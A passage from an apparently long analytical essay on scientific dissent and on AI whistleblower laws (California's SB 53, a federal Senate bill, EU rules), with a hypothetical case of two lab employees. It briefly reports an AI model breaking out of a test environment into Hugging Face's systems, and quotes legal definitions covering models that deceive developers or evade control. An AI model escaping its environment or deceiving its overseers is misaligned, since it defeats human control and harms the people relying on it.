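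A second paper followed in 2005, and *The Wall Street Journal* gave McIntyre sympathetic coverage. Joe Barton, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, then cited the newspaper when he demanded Mann's computer code, a list of his funding sources and a detailed history of his research. Barton had no authority to compel him, but Mann hired lawyers and spent months on the dispute. He or his colleagues later testified at hearings on questions that climate scientists thought they had already answered.

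Biddle and Leuschner think that dissent of this kind can damage inquiry by taking up researchers' time with objections they have already answered, and by making others afraid to study a subject or state their conclusions as strongly as the evidence allows. If they are right, a tool that preserves every objection could make people's beliefs less accurate.

### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

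Biddle and Leuschner looked for a way to recognise harmful dissent without guessing at motives. Some climate sceptics are sincere, and outsiders can rarely prove a scientist's motives. Selfish motives can also help science, as when a researcher who wants fame tries a method that everyone else has neglected.

Biddle and Leuschner started from inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim. A mistake about whether a drug is safe does more harm than a mistake about whether a batch of belt buckles is sound, so the claim about the drug needs stronger evidence. Two scientists can therefore weigh the risks differently without either being biased. Biddle and Leuschner follow the philosopher Torsten Wilholt in saying that researchers are biased when they break a convention of their field to make one result more likely.

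Their main example is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm to health, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some industry researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Toxicologists have a written standard against choosing animals this way, because insensitive rats will seem healthy whether or not the chemical is dangerous.

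Dissent from a hypothesis damages inquiry, according to Biddle and Leuschner, if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventions.
3. The research shows intolerance for risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

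A "producer risk" is the risk of wrongly accepting that a product is dangerous, which mainly hurts the companies that make it. A "public risk" is the risk of wrongly rejecting that danger, which mainly hurts everyone else. The conditions besides the second are needed because bad research is often harmless. Physicists would ignore a careless paper attacking Einstein's account of time, for example, because no industry would gain from spreading it and no politician would summon them to answer it.

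Biddle and Leuschner do not propose banning such dissent. They say that dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful, but that other dissent may be harmful too.

### Why the rule favours caution

The third condition specifies which side the harmful dissenter is on, so the rule fails the swap test by design. Suppose a campaign group tested a harmless plastic on rats that are unusually *sensitive* to oestrogen, and announced that the plastic was dangerous. The group would have broken the same convention as the industry's researchers, but its research could not count as harmful under the rule, because the group would have been intolerant of risks to the public rather than risks to producers.

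The rule could have a considerable effect if an institution used it to decide which dissents to discount. In the earlier example, 20 minorities a year warn and 20 reassure. If a quarter of the dissents on each side broke accepted standards, the rule could remove up to five reassurances but no warnings. If it removed all five, and one in five of the remaining dissents changed a decision, four decisions would move towards caution and three away from it.

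Biddle and Leuschner could defend the imbalance on the grounds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies could pay for far more research and publicity than the people harmed by their products could. In a dispute like that, a rule aimed at producers will catch most of the manufactured doubt.

However, it will miss harmful warnings. In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The journal retracted it in 2010. By then, researchers had spent years testing the link and finding nothing, and some parents had left their children unprotected against measles. The paper violated standards, and wrongly rejecting the vaccine's safety had severe consequences. But Wakefield's error did not favour the manufacturers, so the third condition does not hold. The error harmed both the manufacturers and the children,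 whereas the interests of bisphenol A's producers were opposed to those of the people exposed to it.

### Testing the rule on the Working Group

The result depends first on how one states the hypothesis. The five did not reject the hypothesis that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But the EPA used their work to dispute the hypothesis that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and wrongly rejecting that hypothesis would have severe consequences, so the first condition holds for it.

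There is good evidence for the second. The group reported no acceleration in sea level rise without running a statistical test, as anyone can check, and two scientists it cited say it misrepresented or ignored parts of their work. Wright wrote in the foreword that the report "faithfully represents the state of climate science today". That weakens a defence the group could offer, that it set out to collect neglected evidence as a devil's advocate would, because a one-sided brief is acceptable when readers know it is one-sided and hear the other side as well.

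The third and fourth conditions are harder to settle. The group's objection to costly climate policies seems to protect fossil fuel companies. But Wright argued that restricting energy would keep billions of people poor, and poor people are part of the public. Biddle and Leuschner accept that climate policy affects many people but think the heaviest costs would fall on industries with high emissions.

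It is also unclear whether those industries wanted what the government did with the dissent. According to experts in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026), the American Petroleum Institute and other large industry groups had not fought to repeal the endangerment finding. Without federal rules, companies could face a patchwork of state laws and more lawsuits. Jody Freeman, a law professor at Harvard, thinks companies would prefer a weak regulator to one with no authority. An association of companies that want zero-emission transport sued to overturn the repeal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

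The Working Group probably meets all four conditions if "producers" means companies that sell fossil fuels and the mainstream estimates of climate damage are roughly right. But this conclusion depends mostly on evidence that the group broke scientific conventions, and the same kind of evidence would count just as much against a report that exaggerated the danger.

### Can a rule identify bad dissent?

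The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any rule can reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that nobody has found criteria that do so. Scientists disagree about which standards apply and when someone has broken them. They also disagree about which risks are acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

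The hockey stick dispute supports this objection more than Biddle and Leuschner's account suggests. They describe McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the graph as deeply flawed. The panel that the National Academy of Sciences appointed to examine the graph supported Mann's main findings, but it agreed with the critics that his statistical method could bias the shape of the curve. It found that this made little difference to the result. Someone who had dismissed the critics' papers for breaking conventions would have missed a valid technical point.

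De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think attacking dissenters can backfire. It may discourage scientists with sound objections and make the public suspect that experts are hiding something. Many people oppose climate policies because of what the policies would cost them or because they distrust the institutions involved, and silencing a few sceptical scientists would not change either. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather have scientists earn trust and politicians argue openly about values.

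Their objection is strongest against using the four conditions as a filter. It is a weaker reason to stop judging dissent altogether, because a government agency that receives 400 pages of criticism and one page of insults has to decide which to spend time on.

Boaz Miller offers an alternative in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021). He considers dissent inappropriate under three conditions:

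1. The process that produced it is politically illegitimate.
2. It imposes an unjust distribution of inductive risks.
3. It demands an amount of evidence outside the range that scientists accept.

None of Miller's conditions mentions producers. A company that will not accept any amount of evidence that its product is harmful violates the third condition, and so does a campaigner who declares a product dangerous after one bad result. The distribution of risks could also be unjust either to people exposed to a chemical or to patients who lose a useful drug because of a baseless scare. Miller's conditions therefore come much closer to passing the swap test than Biddle and Leuschner's.

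They are not much easier to apply, because people who disagree about climate policy will often also disagree about what is unjust. The first condition at least concerns facts that a court can establish. The judge found that Wright had assembled the Working Group unlawfully, and the records the government had to release can show who commented on its drafts. A breach of the rules on open meetings does not prove that a process was illegitimate in Miller's sense, but it is firmer evidence than a guess about Koonin's or Curry's motives.

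Miller adds that policymakers should ask what best explains an agreement among scientists. If researchers with different backgrounds and methods reach the same answer, the most likely explanation is that they have found something out. This helps to answer the complaint about consensus enforcement, because enforced agreement would be less likely to appear across satellite data, tide gauges and ice cores.

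### Skewed research and selective publicity

Another response is to leave individual dissenters alone and look at who chooses and spreads the research. Biddle and Leuschner provide much of the argument for this themselves. They think money has little direct influence on most climate research but strongly affects which results reach the public. They also accept that dissent meeting all four conditions would do little damage in a society where nobody spread it widely or used it to attack scientists.

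Selective publicity can mislead people even if every study is sound. Suppose a plastic is harmful and 20 competent laboratories test it, each with a 10% chance of missing the harm. On average, two of them will report that it seems safe. If the manufacturer advertises those two studies and the other 18 attract no attention, the public will hear only that the plastic seems safe. Neither laboratory broke a convention, so the four conditions do not apply.

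A campaign group could do the same with a harmless plastic. If 20 laboratories each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the group could expect about two frightening studies, which it could advertise while leaving out the reassuring ones. Requiring laboratories to register their studies in advance and publish all the results is one remedy for both problems. That rule passes the swap test, and nobody has to decide whether a particular scientist is a bad dissenter.

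Funding can skew research before there are any results to publicise. In 2007, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for work that contradicted the IPCC's latest report. Biddle and Leuschner do not think the offer was necessarily wrong, since scientists often set out to prove a particular point, but an offer open to only one conclusion tends to attract research that favours that conclusion. An AI laboratory that paid outside experts only for finding dangers, or only for finding that its critics were mistaken, would create the same problem.

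### Risks on both sides

Even without selective publicity, a rule that favours caution has to meet an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof, because precautions can also cause serious harm. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a drug to check its safety may let patients die. Sunstein argues that the principle, taken literally, forbids both action and inaction, and that it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

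Wright used a similar argument when he warned that climate policies "based on fear rather than facts" could endanger people. This kind of argument is also a problem for Biddle and Leuschner's distinction between producers and the public, because the patients who need the drug are not producers.

The best reply is to limit the precautionary principle instead of abandoning it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that if a given standard of evidence and harm justifies a precaution, the same standard must not also condemn it. The principle then gives no advice when the harm a precaution would prevent and the harm it would cause are similar and equally well supported, but it still gives advice when one is far worse.

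The ten-person panel's decision depends heavily on the size of each harm. Suppose a month's delay would kill 40 hospital patients but prevent a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. If the aim is to minimise expected deaths, the action threshold is 40/100,000, or 0.04%. If the disaster would kill only 200 people, the threshold is 20%. The patients' deaths count equally in both cases. Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes, so he and Steel are closer than the title of Sunstein's book suggests.

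Dessler and Kopp also say that the Working Group concentrated on outcomes in which everything turns out better than most analysts expect, and that the same approach would be a reason not to buy insurance or keep an army in peacetime. This is a good answer to reassurance that ignores unlikely disasters, but not to someone who has considered the disaster and believes that the precaution will kill more people. That person is also warning about a danger, and a tool that discounted the warning because it suited a producer could lead to deaths.

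### Whose interest does an AI sceptic serve?

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked whether the history of tobacco and climate change might repeat itself with AI. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence was still honest, but that large companies might come to have a strong financial reason to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He expected a campaign to play down the danger to succeed, partly because the subject is so uncertain and partly because there were already many sincere sceptics to quote.

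Part of this forecast looks right. Industry-backed groups were among those attacking people who warned about AI in September 2026. But Baum expected producers to be the ones playing down the danger, and that month the heads of four leading laboratories wanted a slower pace. Their critics accused them of seeking protection from rivals. The four conditions fit this dispute much less well than they fit bisphenol A:

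| Condition | Bisphenol A | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm if people wrongly reject the danger | Illness among people exposed to it | Possibly deaths on an enormous scale |
| Research breaks conventions | Toxicologists have a written standard for choosing animals | Nobody has a validated method for forecasting extinction, though some tests of models can be checked |
| Dissent protects producers at the public's expense | Insensitive rats protect the manufacturers | Scepticism may help a chipmaker or a small developer but hurt a laboratory that would gain from strict rules |
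| The two risks fall on different people | Largely true | Less true, because a catastrophe would also kill producers and a slowdown could deprive the public of benefits |

The first condition is still a reason to act on a lower probability, but it does not show that a particular sceptic is arguing badly. A panel member can accept that a disaster would be terrible and still be right that the alarming test was faulty.

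The second condition is still valid if it applies to both sides. The two who warn should be able to show that the testers switched off the model's internet access, and the two who reassure should be able to show how much of the work the testers did for the model. The laboratory should also publish every test it ran, because publishing only some of them could mislead people in either direction. Forecasts of extinction have no comparable conventions, so the condition can rarely count against anyone here.

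The third and fourth conditions no longer work as a test, because they assume that producers share an interest in denying the danger. They are still useful as questions for every dissenter. If Dario Amodei's warnings are wrong, smaller rivals may have to pay for rules that his company can easily afford. If Jensen Huang's reassurances are wrong, the public may suffer a disaster after he has sold the chips. A tool that disclosed dissenters' interests could also record who would be harmed if each dissenter were wrong.

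An institution that still wanted to be more suspicious of reassurance than of warnings would need evidence that reassurance about AI more often comes from skewed research. Johnston's one-sided collection of posts cannot provide this. A fair comparison would sample claims from both sides, check them all against the same standards, and only then look up who funded them.

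## AI whistleblower laws: protection limited to warnings of danger

SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, favours warnings of danger. It forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but has no matching protection for those who report that managers are exaggerating one. The dissent channels at the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accept both kinds of objection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its starting date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

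### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), an open letter published in June 2024, had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. Time reports that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of these companies.

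The signatories asked AI companies to let staff raise "risk-related concerns" without punishment. They said they limited the request to risk because the companies knew far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems, had only weak duties to tell governments, and had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling anyone but the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

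One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already faced this problem when he left OpenAI. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The argument about financial incentives supports protecting warnings in particular, but the argument about illegality does not. Managers who overstate a danger to hold a product back will often be breaking no law either, and in those cases an employee who objects also lacks the protection given to people who report illegal conduct.

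The letter doesn't make clear whether its principles would protect an employee who thinks a model is safer than managers claim. One principle would forbid retaliation for "risk-related criticism", which could include criticism of exaggerated risks. Another covers only concerns about a company's technologies, which this employee doesn't have. The risks the signatories listed, from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, suggest that they were thinking only of warnings.

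### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is narrower than the letter in three ways.

First, its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not qualify. Amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes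 for narrowing who is eligible.

Second, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

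- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Third, SB 53 protects only reports made to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It would not have protected public posts like those Jacob Coxon wrote on X when he resigned from Anthropic.

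Many warnings therefore fall outside the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this break-in but expected no deaths and only a few million dollars of damage, their warning would not have met SB 53's threshold for danger.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees to report on the same two subjects. The employee needs only a good-faith belief. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, but it must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

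An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but she has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence. If she wins, the court may make the developer pay her legal fees.

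### Two employees at one laboratory

Suppose Ana and Ben both assess catastrophic risks at a large Californian laboratory. They have the same seniority and equally good evidence, and each writes to the Attorney General. Ana reports that a model her managers plan to release could help an amateur make a lethal virus. Ben reports that his managers are exaggerating a similar danger in another model to justify withholding it.

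SB 53 protects Ana if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and that the harm could pass the threshold. It protects her even if her managers have not lied or broken a rule and sincerely disagree with her.

This part of SB 53 fails the swap test because Ben, who is reporting the absence of a danger, cannot use it. He could not qualify by citing the harm of withholding the model. If 60 hospital patients died because a useful model was unavailable, their deaths would not count, since no model would have helped with a weapon, acted without oversight or evaded control. The law also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

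The transparency rules, by contrast, forbid a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, without specifying whether the statement must understate or overstate the risk. Ben would therefore be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe that the laboratory had broken this rule, for example by announcing that a model could design a virus when its own tests showed that it could not. Ana would have the same protection if the laboratory had falsely claimed that the model was harmless.

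A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework, which has to explain how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If managers rigged that assessment, either employee could report the breach, whichever result the managers wanted.

Ben would still face several obstacles. The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so it does not cover managers who are honestly more worried than he is. If they exaggerated only at an internal meeting, a court might have to decide whether the laboratory itself had made a statement. He would also have fewer published statements to challenge, because a developer does not have to publish its transparency report until it releases a model, and his managers are withholding their model. However, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models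 they use internally, and those summaries could also contain exaggerations.

Older Californian laws treat the two alike. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and SB 53 preserves that right for people outside the safety team. If Ana and Ben worked in marketing, either could report a false public statement about risk under section 1102.5, but neither could rely on SB 53's protection for reporting a danger. That protection therefore favours warnings only among employees whose job is to manage these risks.

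Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code bar employers from controlling their employees' political activities. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1979 that these activities can include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. The law would probably protect Ana if she campaigned for a pause in AI development, and Ben equally if he campaigned against one. But this protection doesn't extend to publishing confidential test results, and it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary argument at work about when to release a product.

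If Ben's managers are wrong but have broken no law, he has little protection. Most employers in California can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, and the law does not generally forbid dismissing someone for thinking a danger is overstated.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of report. It would cover current employees, former employees and independent contractors, and let them report to their managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress.

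The bill covers any violation of federal law related to AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in might qualify. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

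An employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, plus compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights, which would make it harder for companies to buy employees' silence.

The bill's broader definition of danger would help Ana much more than Ben, because the danger has to come from the development, deployment or use of AI, and Ben's managers are withholding a model. He would qualify for protection if they had broken a federal law, for instance by lying to a federal agency about what the model could do.

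Sayidali and colleagues point out that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. That law also protects employees who expose government waste, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes. A federal AI inspector who thought colleagues were spending public money on an imaginary danger might have a claim, if the waste was serious enough. The Senate bill adopts the protection for reporting danger but not the one for reporting waste, so it gives Ben no equivalent protection.

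Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500 reports that Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. A single senator can block this procedure by objecting, and KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking many bills this way before the elections. If the bill is still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

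A proposal in the House of Representatives could override part of SB 53. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, included its own whistleblower protections but would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its sponsors later split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the office of one sponsor, Lori Trahan, expected federal rules to replace California's frontier safety law. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules but kept its employment rules, Ana could still report a danger, but Ben could lose the ban on exaggeration, which is his best protection.

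### The European rules

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports that someone has infringed the Act. The protections apply from 2 August 2026, through national laws. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report within the company or to the authorities, and in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, they can go to the press. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove it acted for another reason.

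The directive protects people who report breaches of the rules, whether or not they are warning that AI is dangerous. The AI Act allows fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information, so Ben could report a laboratory that had exaggerated a danger to regulators, just as Ana could report one that had hidden a danger from them. The rule passes the swap test, although Ana and Ben would probably need to work for the laboratory in Europe to rely on it.

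In practice, it will still help Ana more often. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to release a model, even if it is safe. Managers are therefore more likely to break the law by taking too little care than by taking too much.

The table sets out who has protection under each rule, assuming that both employees have reasonable grounds for their beliefs.

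| Rule | Ana (a danger is real) | Ben (a danger is exaggerated) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic danger | Yes | No |
| SB 53, breach of transparency rules | If the laboratory played down the risk or broke its framework | If the laboratory exaggerated the risk or broke its framework |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | If she reports a legal violation | If he reports a legal violation |
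| California Labor Code, sections 1101 and 1102 | For political activity | For political activity |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Yes, even below SB 53's threshold | Only if he reports a violation of federal law |
| EU directive | If she reports a breach of the AI Act | If he reports a breach of the AI Act |

### Use of the laws so far

There is little evidence yet of how employees use the new protections. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual publication need not include complaints employees make only through a company's internal channel.

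The best-documented recent lawsuit relies on older law. In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued in a California court, claiming that the company had dismissed him for objecting to poor safety testing of its chatbot Grok. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his allegation that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, misrepresented a model's measurements to avoid an audit required by EU rules. According to Kim, Ba also told him that "AI will kill us all anyway." xAI had not commented on Kim's claims when the article appeared. Kim lost his job in mid-September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the case will not test the new law's protections.

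Another dispute shows how difficult retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof should make such cases easier for covered employees to prove, but only if their report was about a protected subject.

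### Is the one-sided protection justified?

The best argument for favouring Ana is that her employer usually has more reason to silence her than to silence Ben. If she is right, the laboratory loses sales by acting on her warning, whereas it can earn money by releasing the model if Ben is right that it is safe. Investors and the sales department therefore have good reason to take his side. Confidentiality agreements bind both of them but probably suppress more warnings than reassurances, because a company has less to fear from a former employee who calls its products safe.

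The known cases fit this argument. Kokotajlo, Kim and the OpenAI executive were all warning about dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley's office raised concerns about agreements that might stop employees from speaking in a 2024 letter to OpenAI. But campaigners and reporters concerned about AI safety are more likely to look for silenced warnings than for silenced reassurances, so their lists of cases cannot show how often somebody like Ben keeps quiet.

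The argument is also weaker when managers want to hold a model back, as in Ben's case. Some critics allege that laboratories have exaggerated dangers to win rules against their competitors. An employee with documents proving that a laboratory had done this would be a valuable witness, but he would need legal protection to show the documents to those critics, and SB 53 protects only reports to officials and certain people within the company.

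Ben might face pressure even at a laboratory whose chief executive wanted to release the model, because his manager runs the safety team and his colleagues may see scepticism as carelessness. The same could happen at a regulator whose staff expect blame for accidents but not for delays. SB 53's special protections apply to the people who manage catastrophic risks, who are also the most likely to face this kind of pressure.

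One-sided protection can also distort what officials hear. Suppose 20 members of a safety team disagree with their managers, ten because they think a danger is understated and ten because they think it is exaggerated. If five of the first group report their concerns but only one of the second group dares to, the Attorney General receives five warnings and one reassurance from an evenly divided team. Even if she guessed that others in the second group were staying silent, she would not learn what those nine knew. But protecting warnings could balance the reports if, without protection, fear would leave only one person in the first group willing to speak while five in the second spoke freely.

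The same distortion could affect a laboratory's directors. They must receive every employee's report of catastrophic danger made through SB 53's internal channel, but they need not receive Ben's complaint unless he alleges a breach of the transparency rules. A company could fix this without a change in the law by opening its channel to complaints like Ben's.

Legislators could defend limiting protection to warnings of danger by arguing that missing a catastrophe is worse than delaying a useful product. This preference is explicit in the title of the SB 53 chapter that protects employees, "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models".

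If the same protection covered everyone who thinks a danger is overstated, any employee who disliked a delay could report it and become harder to fire, and a company that wanted weaker regulation could encourage such reports. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by protecting safety staff who report that somebody has falsified or concealed evidence about a catastrophic risk, whether the evidence suggests the risk is high or low. Ana could then report a hidden test that showed the model was dangerous, and Ben could report one that showed it was safe, even if the laboratory had said nothing publicly about either test.
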